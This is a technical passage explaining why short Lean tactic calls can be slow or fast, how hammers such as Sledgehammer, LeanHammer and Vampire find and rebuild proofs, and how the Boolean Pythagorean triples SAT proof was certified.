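$$a^2b(a-b) + b^2c(b-c) + c^2a(c-a) \ge 0$$

when a, b and c are the sides of a triangle. The theorem comes with six assumptions (three that the sides are positive and three triangle inequalities), and the negated goal makes seven. Eighteen hints bring the list to 25 comparisons and 300 pairs, while six hints make 13 comparisons and 78 pairs. Both counts leave out the squares that `nlinarith` adds on its own. The number of pairs falls by a factor of 3.8 and the time by a factor of 4.6, although other things affect the time as well, such as the size of each product.

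Two of the discarded hints, which state that c(a − b)² and a(b − c)² are nonnegative, were especially wasteful. Lean multiplied the two expressions together and included the product in its search, even though it has nine terms of degree six and the inequality to prove has degree four.

The six remaining hints all have degree two, so no sum of hints and assumptions could cancel the degree-four terms in the negated goal. `nlinarith` has to multiply some of these facts together, so good hints are ones whose products might be useful.

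### `omega`, `ring` and `norm_num`

`omega` works on integers and natural numbers. It accepts linear equations and inequalities, as well as division, remainders and divisibility when the divisor is a fixed number. It also uses facts that hold only for whole numbers, for example that 2x + 4y never equals 5.

The one-word proof of `mathd_numbertheory_765` shows how much this can save. The theorem assumes that 24x leaves remainder 15 on division by 1199, so 24x = 1199q + 15 for some whole number q. Because 1199 = 24 × 50 − 1, this rearranges to

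$$q - 15 = 24\,(50q - x).$$

If t is the whole number 50q − x, then q = 24t + 15 and x = 50q − t = 1199t + 750. A counterexample to the theorem would need x strictly between −449 and 0, so t would have to be strictly between −1 and about −0.63, and no whole number is. `omega` uses a general method along these lines. It first solves the equations, introducing new unknowns where necessary, and then compares the bounds on what is left.

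The longer proof listed all 448 values from −448 to −1 instead of solving an equation. It tested each one with `norm_num` and called `omega` on any that remained. This took five times as long as the single `omega` call.

The term that `omega` produces records how the contradiction follows from the assumptions. The tactic may derive other constraints, but it leaves out of the term any that the contradiction doesn't need. Lean's version omits part of the published algorithm, so it can't prove some true statements about whole numbers.

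`ring` proves equations that follow from the ordinary laws of algebra, such as (x + y)² = x² + 2xy + y². It rewrites both sides in a standard form, multiplied out and sorted, and compares the results. In Mathlib the tactic builds a proof of each rearrangement, so the proof term grows with the amount of algebra. The tenth power of a sum of five variables has 1,001 different terms when multiplied out, but an equation between two such powers fits on one line and can be proved with the single word `ring`.

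`norm_num` evaluates expressions with explicit numbers and proves statements such as 2¹⁰ + 1 = 1025 or 3/4 < 7/9. The proof term it produces generally contains a lemma for each operation, so a statement with thousands of operations leads to a long proof. Large natural numbers need not do so, because the kernel can do the arithmetic itself with its fast library.

### `simp` and repeated rewriting

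`simp` simplifies an expression using lemmas, most of them equations such as x + 0 = x. It replaces anything that matches the left side of a lemma with the right side, and repeats this until nothing matches. Mathlib marks thousands of lemmas for `simp` to use, and users can add others in square brackets. `simp_all` simplifies the assumptions as well as the goal, using each assumption to simplify the others, and starts again whenever something changes.

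The proof of the 1984 AIME problem (`aime_1984_p1`) is two lines long, but it applies `Finset.sum_range_succ` 147 times to write out two sums, of 98 and 49 terms. The resulting expressions contain u₁ through u₉₈.

`simp_all` also has to apply the assumption that uₙ₊₁ = uₙ + 1. We can infer this from the rest of the proof, because `linarith` completes it and can't apply a rule that holds for every n. It needs particular equations with the same few unknowns in them. So `simp_all` must reduce all the terms to a common one, presumably u₀. Reducing u₉₈ to u₀ takes 98 rewrites, reducing u₉₇ takes 97, and so on. The totals for the assumption and the goal are

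$$1 + 2 + \dots + 98 = 4{,}851 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2 + 4 + \dots + 98 = 2{,}450.$$

The numbers 4851 and 2450 also appear in the longer proof, in 98u₀ + 4851 and 49u₀ + 2450, because every rewrite adds 1 to the sum. `simp` probably takes fewer than 7,301 steps, since it stores the results for expressions it has already simplified. But the expressions it passes to `linarith` may still contain thousands of separate 1s.

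The longer proof first shows once, for all n, that uₙ = u₀ + n, and then applies this result. It also writes out a sum of 98 terms with `Finset.sum_range_succ`, but that sum is 1 + 2 + … + 98, which `norm_num` can add up. The whole proof takes 0.91 seconds, so writing out 98 terms can't be slow in itself. Most of the short proof's 10.84 seconds must come from terms that contain unknowns and each need their own chain of rewrites.

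The amount of rewriting also depends on a number in the statement. If the first sum had 980 terms, the script would be just as short, but by the same count that sum alone would need 480,690 rewrites. By default, Lean stops a call to `simp` only after 100,000 steps, so one word can trigger a great deal of rewriting.

Most rewrites also add to the proof term. If the two sides of an equation compute to the same value, the kernel can confirm the step even when the term doesn't record it. Otherwise the term must include the lemma's name and the place in the expression where it applies.

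### `interval_cases` and multiplied work

`interval_cases` takes a whole number with known lower and upper bounds and replaces the goal with one goal for each possible value. Scripts often follow it with `<;>`, which runs the next tactic on every goal that the previous one produced. With N values for m and M values for n, the line

```
interval_cases m <;> interval_cases n <;> simp_all
```

runs `simp_all` on up to N × M goals.

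In the last line of the shortened proof of `mathd_numbertheory_711`, the theorem about two numbers with greatest common divisor 8 and least common multiple 112, Lean has to prove 71 × 71 = 5,041 goals, because each number has 71 possible values. It spends about 15 milliseconds on each goal, so a person who tried the last tactic on just one would see nothing wrong.

The longer proof splits on m first and then tries `omega`. `omega` can't use the equation mn = 896 while m and n are both unknown, but the equation becomes linear once m has a value. If m = 27, then 27n = 896 has no whole-number solution. If m = 14, then n must be 64, which violates the assumption that m + n < 72. Each time `omega` rules out a value of m this way, it eliminates all 71 values of n together. Only two values of m remain, leaving at most 2 × 71 = 142 pairs, about 35 times fewer than in the short proof. The time falls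 by a factor of only 15, because the calls to `omega` and the other steps also take time.

`linarith` can discard the failed combinations from its search, but a proof by cases must cover every case. The proof term for the short script therefore has to refute all 5,041 pairs, and the kernel has to check each refutation.

Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Lean Refactor*, give a similar example from another American competition, `amc12_2001_p21`. Four natural numbers a, b, c and d have the product 8! = 40,320 and satisfy

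$$ab + a + b = 524, \qquad bc + b + c = 146, \qquad cd + c + d = 104.$$

The task is to show that a − d = 10. The short proof first evaluates the factorial, then continues:

```
have : b <= 525 := by nlinarith
interval_cases b <;> simp_all <;> nlinarith
```

This creates 526 goals, one for each b from 0 to 525. `simp_all` runs on each goal, and `nlinarith` then runs on those that remain, so `nlinarith` may have to recompute the products it adds in many of the cases. The same approach could have started with fewer goals, because bc + b + c = 146 implies b ≤ 146.

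The longer proof has more than 130 lines. It begins by adding 1 to both sides of each equation, which makes the left sides factor:

$$(a+1)(b+1) = 525, \qquad (b+1)(c+1) = 147, \qquad (c+1)(d+1) = 105.$$

b + 1 divides both 525 and 147, so it divides their greatest common divisor, 21. Likewise, c + 1 divides 21, the greatest common divisor of 147 and 105. Two divisors of 21 whose product is 147 must be 7 and 21. If b + 1 = 7, the four numbers are 74, 6, 20 and 4, and their product is 35,520. If b + 1 = 21, they are 24, 20, 6 and 14, whose product is 40,320 as required, and a − d = 10. The Lean version also uses `interval_cases` to find the values, but only after the greatest common divisors have limited the possibilities. Lu and colleagues report that this version compiles more than twenty times faster than the short proof.

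### `grind`: several methods behind one word

`grind` combines many of these methods in a single tactic. In his slides, de Moura describes it as new automation that he and Kim Morrison developed, released with Lean 4.22 in mid-August 2025. It is modeled on SMT solvers, programs that decide logical formulas mixed with arithmetic and other theories. The Lean Language Reference's *The grind tactic* compares it to a whiteboard. The tactic writes the assumptions and the negation of the goal on the board, and several procedures add new facts based on what is already there until two facts contradict each other.

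Lean's *Init.Grind.Tactics* includes a small example in which f adds one to a natural number and g subtracts one. The theorem `gf` states that g(f(x)) = x for every x, and an annotation makes `grind` use it whenever an expression of the form g(f(x)) appears. The goal is to prove g(a) = b from f(b) = a.

1. `grind` writes down f(b) = a and the negated goal, g(a) ≠ b.
2. It looks for an expression of the form g(f(x)). There isn't one on the board, but a equals f(b), so g(a) counts as g(f(b)), and the theorem applies with x = b.
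3. This adds g(f(b)) = b.
4. Since a and f(b) are equal, g(a) and g(f(b)) are equal too. So g(a) = b, which contradicts the negated goal.

The second step uses *E-matching*, which finds theorems that fit the expressions on the board, taking known equalities into account. The fourth uses *congruence closure*, which works out what follows when equal things replace each other. Lean's standard library contains many annotated theorems, so in a realistic proof one new expression may trigger several theorems, whose results trigger more. The Lean Language Reference's *E‑matching* gives an example in which three theorems about lists, if all are annotated, endlessly produce facts with longer chains of `List.reverse`. To keep such chains finite, `grind` gives each expression a generation number and limits how high it can go. Expressions in the original goal have generation 0, those that come from applying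 a theorem to them have generation 1, and so on.

The Lean Language Reference's *Case Analysis* warns that each extra level of case splitting multiplies the search space. Ten two-way splits in a row could create 1,024 branches. `grind` therefore limits splitting, but users can raise the limits, so a slightly larger number in a script can allow a much larger search.

The tactic also contains specialised solvers. One of them, `lia`, handles linear arithmetic over the integers, and Lean's documentation describes it as complete unless it reaches a step limit. It assigns values to the unknowns one at a time, and when a value breaks a constraint it derives a new constraint and tries again. The documentation's example has two conditions on integers x and y:

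$$27 \le 11x + 13y \le 45, \qquad -10 \le 7x - 9y \le 4.$$

No integers satisfy both, but x = y = 1.5 does, so `linarith` has no contradiction to find among fractions. Combining the conditions shows that x and y must each be 1 or 2. That leaves four pairs, and every one narrowly fails:

| x, y | 11x + 13y (27 to 45) | 7x − 9y (−10 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | **24** | −2 |
| 1, 2 | 37 | **−11** |
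| 2, 1 | 35 | **5** |
| 2, 2 | **48** | −4 |

Another solver handles polynomial equations and, unlike the `ring` tactic, can use assumptions. For example, the one-word proof `grind` shows that if three numbers add up to 3, their squares to 5 and their cubes to 7, then their fourth powers add up to 9.

`grind` produces ordinary proof terms, so the kernel checks its work like that of any other tactic. In a July 2025 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), Morrison said that the terms were often decent but that it was "missing the point of grind-style automation to care what it did", as long as it worked. The user metakuntyyy replied that the step is convenient for whoever writes the proof but a black box for whoever reads it. For example, a reader might want to know if `grind` had split on a number from 120 to 800 and solved each of the 681 cases separately, but a script containing only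 the word `grind` would not show this.

Some problems are too large for this approach. The Lean Language Reference mentions large Sudoku puzzles and graph colouring, which can need thousands or millions of case splits, and recommends `bv_decide` for such problems.

### What makes a short call cheap or expensive

The five pairs of proofs differ in the number of goals or expressions that Lean has to process:

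| Theorem | Longer proof | Shorter proof | Time, longer to shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| `aime_1984_p1` | one formula for every uₙ | up to 7,301 rewrites of single terms | 0.91 s to 10.84 s |
| `mathd_numbertheory_711` | 71 cases, then at most 142 pairs | 5,041 pairs | 4.87 s to 74.63 s |
| `amc12_2001_p21` | factoring, then a few candidates | 526 cases | more than 20 times slower |
| `imo_1983_p6` | 18 hints, at least 300 products | 6 hints, at least 78 products | 5.57 s to 1.20 s |
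| `mathd_numbertheory_765` | 448 cases | one equation, solved directly | 2.50 s to 0.50 s |

The researchers chose these pairs to illustrate speedups and slowdowns, so the pairs don't show how common either is. They do suggest that the time depends much more on the method the tactics use than on the number of words needed to call them. In the first three rows, the shorter script replaces an argument with a calculation that Lean repeats for every term or case. In the last two, it removes unnecessary repeated work.

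A tactic's usefulness depends on where it is used. `omega` proves `mathd_numbertheory_765` by itself because the statement is linear from the start. In `mathd_numbertheory_711`, it can't use the equation mn = 896 until `interval_cases` has fixed m, because the equation is nonlinear before then. Waiting until the script has also fixed n loses most of the possible saving, so the best place for `omega` is between the two splits, where it adds two words to the script, `try omega`.

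A good way to judge how much computation a short call involves is to imagine larger numbers in the statement. If the 1199 in `mathd_numbertheory_765` were a thousand times as large, with a bound to match, `omega` would solve much the same equation with longer numbers and should take little extra time. Checking the values one by one would take about a thousand times as long. With two unknowns, as in `mathd_numbertheory_711`, ranges ten times as long would give a hundred times as many pairs. Each of these changes would add at most a few digits to the script.

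Failed attempts also take time. In the longer proof of `mathd_numbertheory_711`, `omega` fails on two of the 71 values, and `try` lets the proof continue. Those two calls add to the compile time but leave nothing in the proof term. A script that tries several tactics in turn on hundreds of goals can spend much of its time on failed calls.

Users can also make a script longer to give Lean less to do. `simp?`, `linarith?` and `grind?` run the usual search and then suggest a replacement, such as `linarith only [h₁, h₂]`, that lists the facts the proof needs. Lean still searches when it runs the replacement, but among fewer facts. With Mathlib's `linear_combination`, users write the multipliers into the script themselves, so Lean only has to check the algebra.

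## Hammers: external provers behind a one-line proof

Most of the tactics in the last section use only lemmas that a library has marked for them or that the user names. If a proof needs another lemma, the user has to find it in a library that may hold hundreds of thousands. A *hammer* automates this search. It sends the goal and a selection of lemmas to external automatic provers, which search for proofs without human help. If one of them succeeds, the hammer rebuilds the proof inside the proof assistant.

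The first hammer, Sledgehammer, came out in 2007. In *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer*, Zhu, Clune and colleagues (2025) still consider it the most successful. It is part of Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant with a simpler logic than Lean's. A run can use several provers for half a minute, but it usually adds a single line to the script, and Isabelle can run that line in a fraction of a second.

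### From 512 facts to two

*Exploiting Instantiations from Paramodulation Proofs in Isabelle/HOL* (Bartl, Blanchette and Nipkow, 2025) describes a typical run, in which the prover E finds the proof. Some of the settings below come from the Sledgehammer manual, Blanchette's *Hammering Away* (2025).

1. Sledgehammer selects lemmas and definitions that look relevant, in this case 512 of them. This step is *premise selection*. One method scores each lemma by the symbols it shares with the goal, and gives unusual symbols more weight. Another learns from existing proofs. The default combines the two.
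2. It translates the goal and the selected facts into the simpler logic of the external provers. Many of them can't handle a function that takes another function as its input. So `map f xs`, which applies f to every item of a list, may become `app(app(map, f), xs)`, where `map` and `f` are ordinary objects and `app` means "apply".
3. Several provers search at the same time, for up to 30 seconds by default. E finds a proof that uses three of the 512 facts.
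4. Sledgehammer runs E again on smaller sets of facts and finds that two are enough.
5. It discards E's proof and gives the two facts to Isabelle's own proof methods (Isabelle's name for tactics like these), with a default limit of one second each. Only `metis` succeeds, in 23 milliseconds, so Sledgehammer suggests a `metis` call with two lemma names.

`metis` is also an automatic prover. It is weaker than E, but it is part of Isabelle, and Isabelle's kernel checks all its inferences, so users don't have to trust E or the translation. `metis` can often find the proof because it starts from two facts instead of 512.

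Paulson, in *Three Years of Experience with Sledgehammer*, gives a real example from measure theory:

```
hence "x ⊆ space M"
  by (metis sets_into_space lambda_system_sets)
```

The user wrote the first line, which states that x is a subset of the whole space. The keyword `hence` makes the previous statement available, that x belongs to a collection called `lambda_system M f`. Sledgehammer produced the second line, which names the method to run and the two lemmas to give it. By `lambda_system_sets`, everything in the collection is one of the sets of M, and by `sets_into_space`, every such set is a subset of the space. In this case a reader can easily combine the two lemmas, but the line doesn't show which prover found them, how long it took or how many other facts it had to search through.

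### The search, the external proof and the reconstruction

Normally, only the lemma names from the external search remain in the proof. Bartl and colleagues found that a successful Sledgehammer run took 34.2 seconds on average, including selecting and trimming the facts. That is about 155 times as long as the resulting `metis` call, which took 0.22 seconds.

When Isabelle processes the file again, it repeats only the `metis` call. The Archive of Formal Proofs, a large collection of Isabelle developments, contains more than 90,000 such calls. If each took the average time from this test, running them one after another would take about five and a half hours. Repeating a Sledgehammer run for each would take about five weeks. Paulson explains that the developers considered this problem from the start, because someone might want to rerun a proof on a laptop at a conference.

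They first tried to copy each inference of the external proof in Isabelle, but the provers left out so much detail that this worked for only a handful of proofs. Next they used `metis` to fill in each step, which worked much better but produced long scripts that were very hard to read. In the end they discarded the external proof, kept only the lemmas it used, and let `metis` find its own proof. According to Paulson, at least one developer of an external prover could hardly believe that anyone would use his system just to pick out lemmas.

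So the proof that Isabelle accepts may be quite different from the one the external prover found, and `metis` has to search for it again at every check. In Lean, a tactic that rebuilds a proof this way searches during elaboration, so rechecking saved proof terms avoids this smaller search too.

### Following the external proof step by step

A weaker prover may not find a proof that a stronger one has found. Blanchette points out that, in principle, `metis` should eventually find any proof that provers like E can find, but this may take much longer than a second. The alternative is to replay the external proof by checking its steps one at a time.

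Isabelle's `smt` method does this with detailed proofs from SMT solvers, the kind of program that `grind` is modeled on. Sledgehammer tries `smt` along with its other methods and suggests whichever is fastest. *Reconstructing veriT Proofs in Isabelle/HOL* (2019) adds veriT as a second solver and reports that replaying veriT's proof can be faster even when another solver, Z3, found the original one. But an `smt` line contains only the method's name, perhaps some options, and the lemmas, so Isabelle must run the solver again to get a detailed proof unless it has stored one elsewhere. `metis` needs no outside program, but it has to search for a proof instead of following one.

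In *Hammering with Vampire in Lean*, Bodingbauer and Kovács (2026) present a new hammer for Lean that replays proofs from the prover Vampire. They first had to make Vampire's proofs more detailed. Vampire treats "A or B" and "B or A" as the same statement and can switch between them without recording it, but Lean needs a proof of the switch. Their version of Vampire records these changes of order, as well as the values it substitutes for variables. Lean then proves each step as a small lemma, using `grind` for steps that don't fit a known pattern, and joins the lemmas together.

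Their example is about a group in which the square of every element commutes with everything. The claim is that $aba^{-1}b^{-1}$ also commutes with everything, for any a and b. The proof written by hand depends on the equation

$$aba^{-1}b^{-1} = a^2\,(a^{-1}b)^2\,(b^{-1})^2.$$

Writing out the right side as $a\,a\,a^{-1}b\,a^{-1}b\,b^{-1}b^{-1}$ and cancelling confirms the equation. Each of the three squares commutes with everything, so their product does too. With the hammer, the whole proof is the word `vampire`. The script no longer contains the equation, which is the one clever idea in the argument. The proof term still contains all the steps of the proof that Vampire found, though a reader would have to search for them.

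Coq users can also check a solver's proof by reflection. SMTCoq, which Keller (2013) presents in *A Matter of Trust*, uses the solver's proof as the certificate, and the kernel replays it as a computation.

### Whether the script keeps the hammer call

A finished Isabelle script normally doesn't mention Sledgehammer, as *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013) points out. The user has replaced the call with `metis` or another method.

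CoqHammer, the corresponding tool for Coq, works in much the same way. Its command is `hammer`, and when it succeeds it displays a reconstruction tactic for the user to put in its place. *Concrete Semantics with Coq and CoqHammer* (2018) explains that this tactic needs no external prover and has no time limit, so whether it succeeds does not depend on the machine. *QED at Large* (2020) gives an example:

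```
Reconstr.rcrush List.app_eq_unit Reconstr.Empty.
```

`rcrush` is the tactic and `List.app_eq_unit` is a lemma about lists. Like `metis`, the tactic searches for its own proof. *Goal Translation for a Hammer for Coq (Extended Abstract)* (2016) describes an early version that combined a search in Coq's logic with some rewriting and congruence closure. Reconstruction can be difficult because Coq's logic differs more from the external provers' logic than Isabelle's does. *General Automation in Coq through Modular Transformations* (2021) names reconstruction as a main limitation of CoqHammer, since the provers solve a translated goal that bears little resemblance to the original.

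LeanHammer, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives users a choice. They show how it proves that y and gcd(x, y) are equal up to an invertible factor exactly when y divides x. A language model first turns the goal and each available lemma into a list of numbers, and a server returns the 32 lemmas whose lists are most similar to the goal's. Aesop, a proof-search tactic in Lean, then splits the statement into its two directions. For one of them, the external prover Zipperposition receives the top 16 lemmas and finds a proof that uses two. Duper, a prover that runs inside Lean, finds its own proof from those two and the assumption `a`:

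```
duper [a, GCDMonoid.gcd_dvd_left, Associated.dvd_iff_dvd_left]
```

The complete proof takes seven lines, two of which call Duper. LeanHammer is a tactic, so a script can contain the hammer call itself, but Lean then has to select lemmas and search again whenever it elaborates the file, which by default requires the server. If the script contains the seven lines instead, Lean repeats only Duper's part.

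Bodingbauer and Kovács' tool leaves the word `vampire` in the script. It keeps finished proofs until the Lean session ends, after which Vampire has to search again.

If the script keeps the hammer call, compile time includes the external search. If the user replaces the call, compile time excludes the search, even though the same search took place. The script with the call is likely to be shorter but slower to compile.

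### Success rates and lost proofs

Recent tests differ in their goals, their time limits and whether the hammer has to find the lemmas itself:

| Hammer and test | Goals | Source of the lemmas | Time limit | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sledgehammer, Bartl and colleagues | 5,000, from 50 Isabelle developments | automatic selection | by default 30 s for provers, 1 s for `metis` | 64% |
| LeanHammer, Zhu and colleagues | 500 Mathlib theorems | automatic selection | 10 s per prover call, 300 s in total | 30% |
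| LeanHammer, Zhu and colleagues | the same 500 | the human proof | the same | 41% |
| Vampire-Hammer, Bodingbauer and Kovács | 196,083 Mathlib theorems | the human proof | 10 s in total | 49% |

The success rates in the table are not directly comparable because the tests differed. Sledgehammer's goals can include small steps in the middle of a proof, while the Lean tests use whole theorems. Vampire-Hammer also started with the lemmas from the existing proofs, so it did not have to find them, which is a hard part of proving a theorem. With the same kind of help, LeanHammer's rate rose from 30% to 41%. With no selected lemmas, LeanHammer could still prove 17% using only Aesop's built-in rules and the provers. Nearly all the theorems it proved have human proofs of one or two lines.

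Bodingbauer and Kovács also ran five other Lean tools, including `grind` and `simp_all`, on the same theorems. Together these proved 103,696, and Vampire-Hammer proved another 21,158 that none of them could. This is good evidence that Vampire-Hammer can prove theorems the existing tactics can't, at least when someone has already found the lemmas.

For CoqHammer, *QED at Large* quotes a 2018 result of 44.5% on Coq's standard library, but warns that tests on finished libraries are a poor guide to projects in progress, where people may reformulate their goals as they try different approaches. Performance also depends on the subject. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes Sledgehammer's performance on its tasks as "far from satisfactory", but still finds it useful for finishing goals that another search has simplified.

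Once an external prover has found a proof, hammers don't often fail to rebuild it. In the Sledgehammer test, the provers found 3,373 proofs:

- `metis` rebuilt 3,128 of them (92.7%) from the lemma names alone.
- It rebuilt another 44 after Sledgehammer worked out which values to put into the lemmas.
- Sledgehammer turned 37 into longer, step-by-step proofs.
- It lost the remaining 164, or 4.9%.

Bartl and colleagues had switched off the other proof methods in order to test `metis`, so ordinary users should lose fewer.

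In Zhu and colleagues' tests on Lean, 5.3% of the proofs that Zipperposition found were lost with automatically selected lemmas and 4.6% with lemmas from the human proofs, about the same as in Isabelle. The reported figures, 1.2% and 1.6%, look much lower because they are percentages of all the theorems, and Zipperposition found no proof for most of those. The losses amount to only about six and eight theorems, and come from a version of the tool without Aesop. With automatic selection, far more attempts failed earlier, because Lean could not translate 27% of the theorems for Zipperposition and Zipperposition could not prove another 50%.

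### Reading a list of lemma names

A reader can learn from a `metis` line that the goal follows from the listed lemmas and the assumptions at hand. That can be enough, as in Paulson's example. But the list doesn't show the order in which the proof uses the lemmas, how many times it uses each one or what it substitutes for their variables.

Bartl and colleagues illustrate this with an ordering that has a least element ⊥ and a greatest element ⊤. There are two lemmas, which hold for every x:

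$$\text{(1)}\quad \top \not< x \qquad\qquad \text{(2)}\quad x \neq \bot \;\leftrightarrow\; \bot < x$$

From these, Sledgehammer proves that if ⊥ is not less than ⊤, then any two elements a and b are equal. It is hard to see why from the lemmas alone, but easier with the right values:

- With x = ⊤, lemma (2) shows that ⊤ = ⊥, because ⊥ is not less than ⊤.
- With x = a, lemma (1) shows that ⊤ is not less than a, so ⊥ isn't either.
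- With x = a, lemma (2) then shows that a = ⊥.
- The last two steps work for b as well, so a and b are both ⊥.

The list has two names on it, but the proof uses the lemmas five times.

Bartl and colleagues wrote a tool that reads these values off a successful `metis` proof and adds them to the line. This makes the script longer but leaves `metis` less to search for. The average time fell from 0.22 to 0.14 seconds. For one geometry lemma about midpoints, `metis` failed to finish within a second without the values and took 0.05 seconds with them.

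The values can also lead to a simpler proof. To show that x ≤ xⁱ for natural numbers with i > 0, `metis` took 82 milliseconds and used five lemmas. With the values supplied, Isabelle's `auto` method proved it in 7 milliseconds with two lemmas, from which a reader could reconstruct the argument. By one lemma, x is either 0 or at least 1. The case x = 0 is trivial, and the other lemma gives x ≤ xⁱ when x is at least 1.

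Even so, by default Sledgehammer adds the values only when it can't rebuild the proof without them. Bartl and colleagues thought adding them every time would be too disruptive, since most users are happy with the shorter lines.

Sledgehammer can also write a proof in Isar, Isabelle's language for structured proofs, in which each intermediate claim appears with its own short justification. Users can choose how many steps of the external proof to combine into one step of the Isar proof. If they ask for an Isar proof without choosing, Sledgehammer combines at most ten. Blanchette says these proofs can be easier to read and faster to run than a one-line proof, but the feature is still experimental. By default, Sledgehammer tries to write an Isar proof only when it has no working one-line proof.

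People can also write the intermediate claims themselves and use the hammer to fill the gaps. In a course Paulson taught at Cambridge in 2010, students learned to write an outline first, with the placeholder `sorry` where each proof should go, and then tried to replace every `sorry` using Sledgehammer or another automatic tool. A reader of such a proof can follow the main argument without knowing how `metis` justified each step. Smaller steps are also easier for hammers to prove. *Planning to Hammer* (2026) finds that CoqHammer struggles with induction, complicated case analysis and long chains of reasoning, but can prove many of the smaller goals that remain after a person or program has broken the problem up.

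## SAT certificates: the Boolean Pythagorean triples proof

A hammer can usually discard the external prover's proof, because a tactic inside the proof assistant can find another one. This doesn't work when the only known proof is a search through billions of cases. Someone then has to keep a record of the search or be able to regenerate it, and the record can be enormous. The best-known example is the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, a question about colouring numbers.

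Three positive whole numbers a, b and c form a Pythagorean triple if a² + b² = c², as 3, 4 and 5 do. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could determine whether the positive whole numbers can each be coloured red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple is all one colour. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) showed in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* that they cannot. Such a colouring exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not for 1 to 7,825.

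### The colouring problem as a formula

Heule and colleagues turned the question into a formula for a SAT solver. They gave each number i a variable xᵢ, which is true if the number is red and false if it is blue. Each triple needs two *clauses*, which are lists of conditions joined by "or". For 3, 4 and 5 the clauses are

$$(x_3 \lor x_4 \lor x_5) \;\land\; (\neg x_3 \lor \neg x_4 \lor \neg x_5).$$

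The left clause rules out an all-blue triple, and the right clause rules out an all-red one. The numbers up to 7,825 contain 9,472 triples, so the formula has 18,944 clauses. A 19-line C program writes it out. Any choice of values that makes every clause true is a valid colouring, so proving that no valid colouring exists means proving that the formula is *unsatisfiable*, meaning that no choice of values works.

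For the numbers up to 7,824, the solver returns a colouring, which a computer can check against all the triples in a second. For the numbers up to 7,825, it returns only "unsatisfiable", which leaves nothing to check.

There is a short argument for the second answer, of a sort. Since the two colours are interchangeable, we can assume that 2,520 is red. Heule and colleagues found that every valid colouring of the numbers up to 7,824 then makes 5,180 and 5,865 red, and 625 and 7,800 blue. But

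$$5180^2 + 5865^2 = 7825^2 = 625^2 + 7800^2,$$

so 7,825 can be neither red nor blue. This is easy to follow, but the claim about every valid colouring comes from a computer search. Heule and colleagues leave open whether a proof that people could read exists at all.

### A million cases

SAT solvers save much work by looking for forced colors. If 3 and 4 are both red, the second clause above forces 5 to be blue. If 12 is also blue, the triple 5, 12, 13 forces 13 to be red. This process, called *unit propagation*, continues until nothing more follows or some clause becomes false, which shows that the assumptions contradict each other.

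Before starting the search, Heule and colleagues made the formula smaller. The number 3 belongs to no triple except 3, 4, 5, so one can colour every other number first and then choose a colour for 3 that keeps the three from all matching. They therefore removed that triple. With 3, 4, 5 gone, 5 appears only in 5, 12, 13, so they could remove that triple too, and so on. This left 7,336 triples containing 3,745 different numbers. They also fixed 2,520 as red because it occurred most often.

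The method they used next is *cube-and-conquer*. A *cube* is a set of assumptions about some of the variables. For two variables x and y, one could use three cubes:

- x is true;
- x is false and y is true;
- x is false and y is false.

If the cubes cover every possibility and each leads to a contradiction, the formula is unsatisfiable. It is hard to choose cubes that make the remaining problems easy without creating too many. A *look-ahead* solver does this by trying out assumptions, measuring how much each simplifies the formula, and splitting on the most useful variable. Heule and colleagues' solver produced exactly a million cubes, with between 12 and 49 assumptions each. It then split each cube again, which gave billions of smaller cases. A different kind of solver worked through these cases, learning a new clause from every contradiction and reusing what it had learned from one case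 in the next.

The splitting took about 21,900 CPU hours (a CPU hour is one processor core working for an hour), and the solving took about 13,200. On 800 cores, the whole job took about two days. Heule and colleagues estimated that it would take 300,000 CPU hours with the look-ahead solver's default settings. They reduced this to 35,000 by manually adjusting the numbers in the solver's formula for choosing variables.

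### How a checker follows a DRAT proof

SAT solvers are complicated programs, so an answer of "unsatisfiable" is weak evidence on its own. Most solvers can also write out a proof, usually as a list of new clauses in a format called DRAT. In the simplest case, each new clause follows from the formula and the clauses before it, and a checker can confirm this by unit propagation. The last clause is the empty clause, which contains no conditions and so can never be true.

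Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives an example with two variables and four clauses:

$$(1)\; x \lor y \qquad (2)\; x \lor \neg y \qquad (3)\; \neg x \lor y \qquad (4)\; \neg x \lor \neg y$$

No choice of values makes all four true. In the usual file format, x is variable 1, y is variable 2, and a 0 marks the end of a clause. The DRAT proof is

```
1 0
0
```

The first line adds the clause "x". To check it, the checker sets x to false. Clause (1) then forces y to be true, which makes clause (2) false, so x must be true and the checker accepts the new clause. The second line is the empty clause. Since x is now true, clause (3) forces y to be true, which makes clause (4) false. This contradiction follows without any assumption, so the four clauses are unsatisfiable.

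DRAT allows two other kinds of step. A line can delete a clause that the proof no longer needs, so that the checker doesn't have to search through it. (The D stands for deletion.) A line can also add a clause that doesn't follow from the others, provided that adding it can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. Heule and colleagues needed this second kind of step to make 2,520 red. Swapping the two colours turns any valid colouring into another, so if there is a valid colouring, there is one with 2,520 red, even though the formula doesn't imply that 2,520 is red.

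Their complete proof has three parts. The first justifies the simplified formula. The second derives a clause for each of the million cubes that rules the cube out. For example, a contradiction from "x is false and y is true" yields the clause "x is true or y is false". The third derives the empty clause from these million clauses, which shows that the cubes covered every possibility.

### The 68-gigabyte certificate

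The DRAT proof takes up almost 200 terabytes. Heule and colleagues checked all of it, which took about 16,000 CPU hours, somewhat longer than the solving phase. The best compression they could find brought it down to 14 terabytes, still too much to share, so they published a 68-gigabyte certificate instead.

The certificate contains the cubes but not the proofs that they fail. Because the cubes form a binary tree, the certificate can store a single variable or negated variable for each cube. It is nearly 3,000 times smaller than the full proof. Anyone who wants to check the proof must first recreate it in DRAT format by running a SAT solver on every cube again, which takes about 13,000 CPU hours.

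| Starting point | Size | CPU hours needed to end up with a checked proof |
|---|---|---|
| program that writes the formula | 19 lines | 21,900 to split, 13,200 to solve, 16,000 to check |
| cube files | 68 gigabytes | 13,000 to rebuild, 16,000 to check |
| full DRAT proof | almost 200 terabytes | 16,000 to check |

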